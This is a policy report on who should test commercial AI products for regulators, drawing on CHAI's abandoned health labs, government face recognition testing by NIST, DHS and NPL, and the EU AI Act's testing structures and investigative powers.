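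In 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a private company that would run them on developers' models. Scale AI, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, argues that this is cheaper and faster than a government laboratory, which would take a long time to build and would probably still not meet demand. The arrangement also suits regulators poorly. It tests models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and developers choose whether to take part and whether the institute sees the results. A company that suspected its product was unsafe could therefore stay away or withhold the results.

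In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would take away some of these choices. A new federal body would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies and decide which auditor examines which company. An auditor could then no longer win work by being lenient. But the fees are opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or their customers made them join. The proposal is mainly about model developers, but a regulator could use the same method to have a product tested if it had the legal power to obtain it.

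Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to separate assessors from the companies they assess. Leading developers might each pay in 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. An assessor that worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. The main difference from the clearinghouse is that industry would set up the fund, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association.

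Licensing relies more heavily on the market. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue that governments should set the goals and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. They say that legislatures and public regulators lack the specialised knowledge to write detailed rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. Connecticut has passed a law that includes a pilot for up to five independent organisations, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. Under a licensing scheme, companies still choose which regulator to pay, so the government would have to watch for regulators that attract customers by being lenient.

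### The health laboratories that never opened

American health care nearly tried private testing on a large scale. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a non-profit whose members have included the Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Microsoft and Amazon. In December 2023, its leaders called for a national network of laboratories to test medical AI against agreed standards. They were concerned that hospitals tested AI in different ways and with very different resources, and they described the laboratories as a "shared resource", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands*. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 laboratories across the country and said at least 32 companies were interested.

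CHAI got quite far in preparing to certify laboratories. In October 2024, it published draft certification rules and promised a final version by the end of April 2025 (CHAI 2024). An accreditation body helped write the draft, which drew on ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories (Miliard, *CHAI*).

The business plan was much less clear. In the same month, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas and asked who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay for testing and how poorer hospitals would benefit. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would open by the end of the year. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson said CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would most want products tested before hospitals bought them,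 but they turned out to want monitoring afterwards. One of the country's richest hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

CHAI replaced the laboratories with what it called assurance resource providers, companies that sell testing or monitoring. One of them, BeeKeeper AI, worked much as a laboratory would have. Two medical schools gave it patient data, and it ran heart-failure algorithms from different vendors on the data in a secure environment. But the rules for these providers gave the developer a great deal of control. Under CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, the developer approves the parameters that the performance report must meet, and publishing the results is optional. CHAI also says there that the providers are not part of any government regulatory process.

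CHAI also faced political opposition. In October 2025, two senior US health officials accused it of trying to act as a quasi-regulator and wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI. It had certified two laboratories by that time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, although Anderson said he had given up the original idea months earlier. In February 2026, CHAI told its partner companies to stop calling themselves certified.

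The network collapsed before the officials attacked it, so the attack can't have been the cause. A better explanation is that nobody had to use the laboratories and the hospitals didn't want what the laboratories were going to sell. A regulator that orders tests would create the missing demand, though somebody would still have to pay. The network never got far enough to show whether private laboratories can test well. It is also a single case, and members complained about poor communication and constant changes of plan, which a better-run organisation might have avoided.

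Testing is still needed. In December 2026, Anderson argued that the biggest obstacle for medical AI is the lack of proof that the tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).

### Objections to a public laboratory

A single laboratory could become a bottleneck. Scale AI is probably right that no government laboratory could test everything, and eight regulators would argue about whose products to test first. If companies needed a pass before they could sell, delays would keep good products off the market. If the laboratory mostly tested products already on sale, at a regulator's request, sales could continue during the wait, but customers would remain exposed to any fault. The laboratory could send routine tests to private firms and keep the difficult and disputed ones. It should then choose and pay those firms itself, so that they don't depend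 on the companies whose products they test.

Governments hire slowly and pay less than private AI firms. A research centre outside the civil service would help with pay but would take time to create. The Federation of American Scientists found that two earlier American centres took roughly 12 to 18 months to set up after the first public notice. Departments have also micromanaged some of these centres or let their missions drift. However, a government can more easily afford the staff it needs to test a bank's AI assistant. That work requires good test engineers, statisticians and people who know banking, and seldom requires people who could design the next frontier model.

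The fear of political interference is well founded, given how closely the White House has drawn in CAISI's officials. The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly for this reason. It argues in its memo that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have reduced the expertise and independence of federal agencies and left them more open to partisan influence. But the clearinghouse that assigns the auditors would also be a federal body, and a government that wanted to protect a favoured company could put pressure on its staff. CHAI was private, and it still lost two of its most prominent members after officials attacked it. Better protection might come from a director with a fixed term, a multi-year budget, and a rule that the laboratory sends its full results to the regulator before any minister sees them. These measures would not stop a determined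 government, but they would make interference easier to notice.

A public test can also give false reassurance. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks could treat a federal check of a model as a seal of inspection, even though it wouldn't cover their own products. Rees called her proposed test a "fail-safe" that would leave banks' own checks in place. But if regulators accept a certificate as proof of basic checks, as the adoption plan suggests they might, banks will have less reason to do those checks themselves. A laboratory can reduce this risk by stating exactly which version it tested and which faults it looked for, and by avoiding a general label such as "safe".

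If a single shared laboratory uses a faulty method, every regulator that relies on it makes the same mistake, whereas separate laboratories might get different results and expose the fault. Some of the money saved by sharing could pay for a second laboratory to repeat a sample of the tests.

### Dependence on companies for access and computing

A public laboratory with honest staff and secure funding could still rely on the companies it tests for access to their models, or for the computers it uses to run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this reliance matters and defines independence by three conditions. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and report them without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies their resources. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests,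 and their institution must last long enough to keep testing.

The researchers looked for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They began with more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. For each project, they recorded who decided what to test and how to score it ("design authority") and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models ("infrastructure authority"). Three researchers classified every project separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

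Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their design and their infrastructure. One was a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, funded by a foundation grant. The other, a South African project called SAfriSenti, used its institutions' own hardware and some rented computing. Projects that controlled the design but not the infrastructure reached partial independence at most. One of them, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI, one of the companies under test.

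Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run tests. They also relied on public documents and studied only 12 projects, too few for statistical analysis. The study showed how easily an evaluator can end up in a position where a company could stop its work, but it did not show that the credits changed Uhura's findings.

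To see whether a lack of money alone was the cause, the researchers also examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten AI safety institutes, most of them from rich countries. The institutes tested models and AI agents to improve their own methods, not on behalf of product regulators. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the exercise on agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but according to the published reports, the lead institute ran them. The reports don't record Kenya running any model, but they don't record Canada, a rich country, running one either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether the two countries wanted this arrangement.

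A public laboratory may find it easier to avoid depending on AI companies for computing than for access to their products. Sunbird's study used only about 20 hours on powerful graphics processors, and an evaluation of fetal ultrasound software in five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade processor. The African hospitals lacked expertise and authority over that evaluation. A product laboratory could need much more computing to test a large language model, but it could buy or rent that from a company whose products it wasn't testing. If a provider refuses access to a product, the laboratory needs legal powers to get it, either its own or the regulator's, and the existing institutes mostly work by agreement with developers.

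Governments can create dependence as well. All 12 projects ran on time-limited resources, and a public laboratory whose budget comes up for renewal every year would have a similar weakness. Adan and colleagues recommend multi-year access on written terms.

They also recommend that each participant in a joint exercise lead at least one family of tasks, including its scoring. The same rule would suit regulators that share a laboratory, as they would under the EU's pilot. Without it, a small regulator could end up in Kenya's position, contributing questions about its sector while the laboratory's staff decided which answers were wrong.

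## What has government testing of face recognition products shown?

Government laboratories have tested face recognition for longer than almost any other kind of commercial AI, so the record of that testing is good evidence of what a public laboratory can achieve. NIST in the United States tests software that compares faces. The Maryland Test Facility, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses, tests that kind of software together with cameras and people. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tests the versions that police forces use or plan to use. No regulator ordered any of the tests described here. The tests served the agencies that buy face recognition, the companies that make it and, in NIST's case, anyone who wants to compare products.

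### How NIST tests the software

Developers submit their software to NIST as a compiled file, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. The software must use an interface that NIST specifies, so every entry runs in the same way. NIST runs it on photos that the developers never see and publishes the error rates beside the developers' names. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, most entries are prototypes from commercial suppliers' research laboratories. NIST tests one component of a product, and the version on sale may differ from the one it tested.

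The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and treats the photos as showing the same person if the score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when photos of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photos of the same person score below it.

Suppose a laboratory compares 10,000 pairs of photos of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person. If the threshold is 80 out of 100 and five of the different-person pairs reach it, the false match rate is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If 20 of the same-person pairs score below it, the false non-match rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. Raising the threshold to 90 might cut the false matches to one (0.01%) but increase the false non-matches to 60 (6%). An error rate therefore means little unless the laboratory also states the threshold.

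A passport gate makes one comparison, but a police search compares one photo with a whole database, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate were one in a million and the comparisons were independent, a search of 180,000 photos would produce at least one false match about 16% of the time (1 − 0.999999¹⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰). Laboratories therefore use the false positive identification rate for searches. To measure it, NIST explains in a presentation, testers search for people who aren't in the database and calculate the share of searches that return anybody at or above the threshold.

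### The 2019 study and the position in 2026

In December 2019, NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a study of whether face recognition software worked equally well for everyone. NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. It announced that most of the algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups.

False match rates for photos of people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline, although most rates stayed under 1%, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. The association is a trade body and has an interest in playing down the gaps between groups. One algorithm it cites had a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, which would produce 250 and 1,000 false matches per million comparisons.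 The Security Industry Association (2020) also stressed that the most accurate algorithms showed "undetectable" differences. This is a good reason to test the particular algorithm an agency uses, since neither the best nor the average result describes it.

By March 2026, NIST's one-to-one test, which compares pairs of photos, had more than 350 entries. An algorithm from Iris ID, ranked 112th in a category for border photos, failed to match 1.08% of pairs showing the same person at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

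Companies care about these rankings. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, advertised its top result in NIST's search test as proof of its leadership. New versions can also climb quickly. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that one from the identity company Entrust rose from 289th to 178th in one category. CHAI's planned health laboratories never found customers, whereas NIST's test is free and gives suppliers a result to show buyers.

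However, publishing the results has not closed the demographic gaps. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps remained in September 2026, even though the ranking of the leading companies changed.

### Whole systems at the Maryland Test Facility

NIST's test uses existing photos, so it doesn't cover how well a camera photographs a face. The Maryland Test Facility, near Washington, includes that step by having volunteers walk past companies' equipment in conditions that imitate a place such as an airport. In 2019, according to FedScoop, more than 400 paid volunteers took part, using side-by-side lanes that each had a different company's equipment.

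The 2019 test combined 14 systems for capturing images with 15 matching algorithms, and the goal was to identify 99% of the volunteers. Four algorithms identified everyone when they used the same capture system, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing*. But a contractor who supported the tests said in a webinar covered by Defense Daily that a buyer who paired a capture system with an algorithm without further testing had only about a 12% chance of meeting the goal. The test also included iris and fingerprint systems, none of which met the goal, so the odds for face recognition alone may have been better. Even so, a buyer could choose an excellent algorithm from NIST's list and end up with a poor system.

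In the 2021 test, DHS tried 50 combinations of five cameras and ten algorithms. Three-quarters of the errors arose while the system was taking the photo, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. Testing the matching algorithm alone would therefore miss most of the errors. If a system with that pattern failed 40 people in 1,000, a perfect matching algorithm would still leave 30 failures.

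Accuracy also depends on conditions. When volunteers wore masks in 2020, the median system identified about 77% of them and the best identified 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*.

A test with people can also measure things that a test with photos can't. In 2022, the systems had to photograph small groups who had opted in while ignoring bystanders. Of the 40 combinations, 37 captured fewer than 1% of the people who had not opted in, according to IAPP's *Tests of biometric image systems show promise during DHS 'tech rally'* (2023). Some systems' performance varied across demographic groups.

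The Maryland method has its own weaknesses. DHS gives companies code names in its published results, so a buyer can't look up a particular product. The tests are also far too small to measure rare errors. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports that 575 people volunteered that year. They form about 165,000 different pairs, too few to establish a false match rate of one in a million. A laboratory needs both kinds of test to find both common and rare failures.

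### Britain's tests of police software

NPL tests particular versions of products for the police and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Its first study, National Physical Laboratory (2023), tested software from the Japanese company NEC in three police uses: live cameras that look for people on a watchlist, searches for an unknown person in a photo after an incident, and photos that officers take on the street. With a watchlist of about 178,000 photos, the software produced no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or above, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told MPs that the result was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system" and did not apply to others.

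NPL's next test showed that he was right to be careful. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), examined version 5.5 of the Cognitec software that police across the UK use to search the Police National Database. The testers used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, with some police cadets. They searched for these people among about 180,000 police custody photos, divided equally between women and men of Asian, Black and white ethnicity. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

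The table shows how often the software found the right person, and how often it returned somebody when the right person wasn't there.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
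| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The same software could therefore look fair or very unfair depending on one setting. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the 9.9% figure is imprecise. Its standard error of 2.6 points gives a range of roughly 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the figure for white volunteers.

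A false positive mainly affects the person whose custody photo the search returns, because that person may become a suspect. Which groups are most affected depends partly on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. When NPL weighted the searches to match arrest figures, in which white men predominate, Black women's share fell to 9%.

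Real searches are harder than NPL's tests. Police often start with a still from CCTV or a doorbell camera, whereas NPL's photos were in focus and showed the face clearly. The real database is also about 100 times larger, with some 19 million photos. In a later study of live face recognition, NPL says that false positive rates grow roughly in proportion to the number of photos, as long as the rates are small. By that rule, the false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20% in the real database. This is only a rough guide, because the real database has a different mix of people.

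### What the authorities did with the results

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

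The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been false. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive, but also about 7% of the correct matches. It would probably remove more correct matches if the photos were blurred. Nobody published a comparison on real cases that could have settled the argument.

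The public found out in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell journalists which threshold the police were using, but the summary says the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In NPL's table, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

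The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only a week or so earlier, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office, and asked for "urgent clarity". The ICO has since audited several police forces. Essex Police had found possible accuracy and bias risks and paused its live face recognition before its audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

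The Home Office's main defence was that trained officers check every potential match. NPL's test left out this check, so its figures could neither support nor refute the defence. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to look into it, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches. Some users submitted photos that were blurred or showed several faces. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

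The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photos as the Cognitec test. At thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found the right person every time and returned no false positives. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over.

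In 2025, the Home Office correctly said that the new algorithm could run at settings that produced no significant differences between groups. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described it as "highly accurate and without bias" and didn't mention settings. A perfect score also means that the test has become too easy to distinguish this algorithm from a better one, or to show how well it works on poor CCTV images. Police forces can start using it in 2027. The government also plans to require independent bias testing of police technology and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using it.

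The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tests live cameras with a method that falls between NIST's and Maryland's. In 2022, volunteers walked past police cameras during five real deployments, and NPL can replay the recordings through new software. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) did this with a watchlist of 180,000 photos, then scaled the results down to 18,000, which is closer to what police might use. With the smaller watchlist and a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist and gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who weren't on it. NPL found no significant differences between demographic groups at that setting, but judged the software inequitable at a threshold of 50. The place and day affected recognition slightly more than demographics did, with rates ranging from 84% on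 Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

### What carries over to language-model products

A test should cover the product's settings. A bank's assistant has no face-match threshold, but it has standing instructions and filters that the bank can make stricter or looser. If a laboratory tests the assistant with strict filters and the bank later loosens them, the laboratory learns little about what customers see. The regulator would need to know the settings in use and any changes to them. The Home Office wouldn't disclose the settings in use for the police database.

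NIST's method of testing on unseen data can also be used for other AI models, and NIST began doing so in 2026 in its AITE programme. Scoring the results is harder for language models than for face recognition, where two photos either show the same person or don't, and a computer can count the mistakes. A language model's reply about a refund can be correct but incomplete, or so confusing that the customer gives up, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an error.

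Face tests also produce far more measurements from the same amount of material. A laboratory can form almost two million pairs from 2,000 photos of different people, but if it puts 2,000 customer questions to a bank's assistant, it gets only 2,000 replies unless it repeats them. The laboratory can therefore measure a false match rate of one in 100,000 fairly easily, but to estimate an equally rare error in the assistant, it would have to score hundreds of thousands of conversations.

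Face recognition software also stays the same for longer. The police were still using Cognitec's version 5.5 when the company had reached 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. This kept old faults in use, and Cognitec says later versions greatly reduced the bias. But it also meant that NPL's results still applied when they came out. In the fifteen months between the police chiefs learning of the bias and the public learning of it, a bank's assistant might run on several different models.

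Governments also have an unusual advantage in testing face recognition, because they already hold enormous numbers of photos from their own work. One NIST evaluation used more than 30.2 million photos of 14.4 million people. Governments have no comparable archive of conversations between banks and their customers, so a laboratory would have to obtain them from banks or recruit people to create them. NPL's use of 401 volunteers, who agreed to the reuse of their photos, may be a more practical model. Large archives also create legal problems. The police inspectors found that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted.

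## What has the European Union set up to test AI for its authorities?

The AI Act requires the European Commission to provide a testing service for regulators in the European Union. They should be able to use it to order tests of AI products, whereas no regulator ordered the American and British tests of face recognition. As of December 2026, there is no public record that the Commission has designated such a service. The EU does have a small pilot project, with no results on public record, and a much larger network of laboratories that work for companies.

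### What the law requires

Article 84 of the AI Act calls this service a Union AI testing support structure. It is meant to support enforcement and strengthen the member states' capacities, according to Recital 152 in the Act's preamble. A country with only a few officials working on AI could have a product tested without building its own laboratory.

The article takes the structure's tasks from Article 21(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on checking products already on sale. That law introduced "Union testing facilities", laboratories that test products when an authority asks, give independent technical or scientific advice, and develop new methods of analysis. For AI, most of the early work may be developing methods, since there are few agreed ways to test AI products.

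Only public bodies can ask for help. National market surveillance authorities and the Commission can request tests. According to Article 84 in *AI Act Documents*, they can also request advice, as can the AI Board, a committee of member state representatives. A bank can't order a test to advertise the result, and a customer who thinks an assistant is faulty has to persuade an authority to act.

Under the 2019 regulation, the Commission may designate a member state's public laboratory or one of its own as a testing facility. The laboratory must be accredited, meaning that a national accreditation body has confirmed its competence to do particular tests. It may work only for public authorities, so it can't earn money from the companies whose products it tests. Authorities may still use other laboratories.

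It is unclear whether all these rules bind an AI testing structure, because Article 84 refers only to the list of tasks. When the Commission invited bids for a pilot in 2024, it assumed that the structures would serve only public bodies. Accreditation is a harder problem, because accreditation bodies normally check a laboratory against documented methods, and few such methods exist for products such as a bank's AI assistant. If the Commission required accreditation from the start, the structure might have to wait years for suitable methods. Without accreditation, a company that failed a test would have an obvious reason to dispute the result.

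### Who pays

Under the 2019 regulation, the laboratories receive payment for their work, and the EU budget may cover that payment. Article 15 also lets member states authorise their authorities to reclaim the full cost of dealing with a non-compliant product, including testing, from the company responsible.

If an authority ordered ten tests at €50,000 each and three products failed, it could reclaim €150,000, but public money would have to cover the other €350,000. An authority with a small budget therefore has a reason to test only products it already suspects, although it would learn more about the market from a random sample.

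### How toys and radio equipment got their laboratories

The Commission has already designated laboratories under Article 21 for other products. In 2022, it adopted a procedure for choosing them, which the European Union intended for fields that are short of laboratory capacity, as AI is. Public laboratories in the member states respond to an open call, while the Commission appoints its own laboratories directly, according to the copy of the procedure on Lexaris, an online collection of laws.

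The European Commission used an open call to choose testing facilities for radio equipment and toys. It announced its choices in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/733* (2023) in April 2023, almost four years after the EU adopted the regulation. If the process took as long for AI, counting from the adoption of the AI Act in June 2024, the first designation would come in spring 2028. One precedent is a weak basis for a forecast. Designation could take longer for AI because few public laboratories have experience testing AI products, or less time if the Commission appointed one of its own laboratories.

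Article 84 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it sets no deadline for the Commission to designate the first testing facility. Until the Commission does so, a national authority that wants an AI product tested has to find a laboratory itself.

### The pilot project

In February 2024, before the AI Act was final, the Commission invited bids for a pilot to prepare the testing structures. It offered €1.5 million and would cover all eligible costs, according to the call document, the European Union's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024). The project was to last 24 months, according to EuroAccess's funding guide, *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*.

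The winner had to work out how to test whether AI systems comply with the Act, and what staff and equipment a permanent structure would need. It then had to try the approach on some AI systems. It was also supposed to advise authorities, train their staff and help European standards bodies develop ways to check high-risk systems. By the end, it had to deliver tested procedures and tools, training material, and recommendations for a permanent structure.

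This is a lot of work for €750,000 a year. If each employee cost €100,000, the whole budget would go on seven or eight people, leaving no money for computers. That could be enough for a plan and some trial tests, but not for a service that 27 countries could use regularly. The same call offered €6 million for tools and advice to help companies and public bodies comply with the Act, and €2 million to support regulatory sandboxes, so testing for authorities received the smallest of the three budgets.

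Public bodies and private companies could both bid. The Commission allowed bidders controlled from outside the eligible countries only if they could guarantee the EU's security interests. The work might involve sensitive information about critical infrastructure or police systems, and a foreign government could force such bidders to hand it over.

Bidding closed in May 2024, and the Commission planned to sign the grant in February 2025. No public record names the winner or describes what the pilot has produced. Ideal-ist's online record of the call, *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, lists it as closed and gives only an estimated signing date. If the project began on schedule, it will run until early 2027, so its final results may not be due yet. For now, national authorities can't use its methods to prepare their own tests, and outside experts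 can't check them.

### What authorities can demand from companies

An authority can start an investigation without a testing structure. Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train, validate and test it, limited to what they need for their work. They can get this access remotely where appropriate, and must keep what they receive confidential.

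The conditions for access to source code are stricter. An authority can get the code only if it gives reasons for its request and needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

A financial supervisor might suspect that a credit-scoring system treats older applicants unfairly. The supervisor could examine the training data and then run pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. It would have a right to the code only if these tests didn't settle the question, and it could then use the results to justify its request. A supervisor without access to a laboratory would find it much harder to show that it had exhausted testing.

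These powers apply only to high-risk systems, and a bank's customer-service assistant usually isn't one. For other systems, the authority has to rely on its general powers under the 2019 regulation, which let it demand documents, inspect premises and obtain product samples under a false identity. To test a chatbot, an official might open an ordinary account and ask questions as a customer, so the authority would test the version customers use.

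The AI Act also has few rules for such an assistant. It requires the bank to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine, but its accuracy requirements cover only high-risk systems. If a test showed that the assistant misstated customers' refund rights, the authority would probably need consumer or banking law to act on the result.

### New dates for the rules

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. It left Articles 74 and 84 unchanged.

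| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
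| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission therefore has more time to designate a structure before authorities need it for high-risk systems, but the delay weakens the case for funding one now.

Many older systems will remain exempt from the high-risk rules even after these dates. The rules apply to a system already on sale only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A credit-scoring product launched in November 2027 could stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the requirements if its provider left the design alone. A laboratory could help detect design changes by comparing the product's behaviour before and after the date. A difference would give the authority grounds to demand the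 provider's records, though it would not prove that the design had changed.

Authorities can already test whether systems comply with the ban on sexual images. The ban covers systems built to make such images and can also cover general image generators. A provider breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A laboratory could try known ways around the system's filters and record how often they worked and whether the results could be repeated.

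The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate. It defines safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. If one image generator let through 1 in 1,000 attempts and another 1 in 10, the test would clearly show the difference, but the authority would still have to decide whether 1 in 1,000 was good enough. Testing safeguards against child abuse material would also need a legal basis in national law, because producing the material can be a crime.

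### The Commission as supervisor

The Digital Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor under the AI Act for two groups of AI systems. The first covers systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group. The second covers systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, or are themselves such platforms.

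The AI Office therefore supervises a model developer's own chatbot, while the national authority supervises a bank's assistant built on another company's model. Some systems fall outside the AI Office's remit even when the same company developed the model, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. Financial supervisors also keep responsibility for the systems that banks provide for their own financial services, even if the bank developed the model.

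The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, along with some additional ones. It can order a company to provide access to its system, explain how it works, and preserve data and documents. It can also appoint outside experts and enter a company's premises in the EU, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. If a company resists, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

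National authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate one of these systems if they have good reasons to suspect an infringement. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A chatbot could run on a different model by then, so the authority should save its own test results and ask the AI Office to have the company preserve the relevant records.

The AI Office is also responsible for testing some high-risk systems before they go on sale, if the Act requires an outside assessment. The Commission must assign these tests to notified bodies rather than run them in its own laboratory, and it can remove the work from a body that does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. Providers normally choose their own notified body, so having the Commission choose gives the body less reason to please the provider.

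Few products are likely to go through this process. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessment, and the AI Office would handle only those in one of its two groups. An example might be emotion-recognition software that a company built on its own general-purpose model.

The Digital Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office but sets no amount. The Office can reclaim its full costs, including staff and technical costs, from a company that broke the rules. Public money has to cover investigations that find no breach, as it does for national authorities.

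### The larger programme for companies

The EU spends far more on helping companies test AI before they sell it. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* are networks of laboratories and test sites, with €40 million to €60 million for each project. Four opened in June 2023, for health care, food and farming, manufacturing, and cities. They had 128 partners from research, industry and public organisations, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions* (2023).

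Companies apply to these facilities for help improving their products. LNE, France's national testing laboratory, leads the French partners in three of the projects and accepts applications from any European company or organisation developing AI or robotics. Start-ups and small firms can get a subsidy if they have a fairly advanced prototype.

| | Pilot for authorities | Facilities for companies |
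|---|---|---|
| Total budget | €1.5 million | Over €220 million |
| EU contribution | €1.5 million | €110 million |
| Duration | 2 years | 5 years |
| EU contribution per year | €0.75 million | €22 million |

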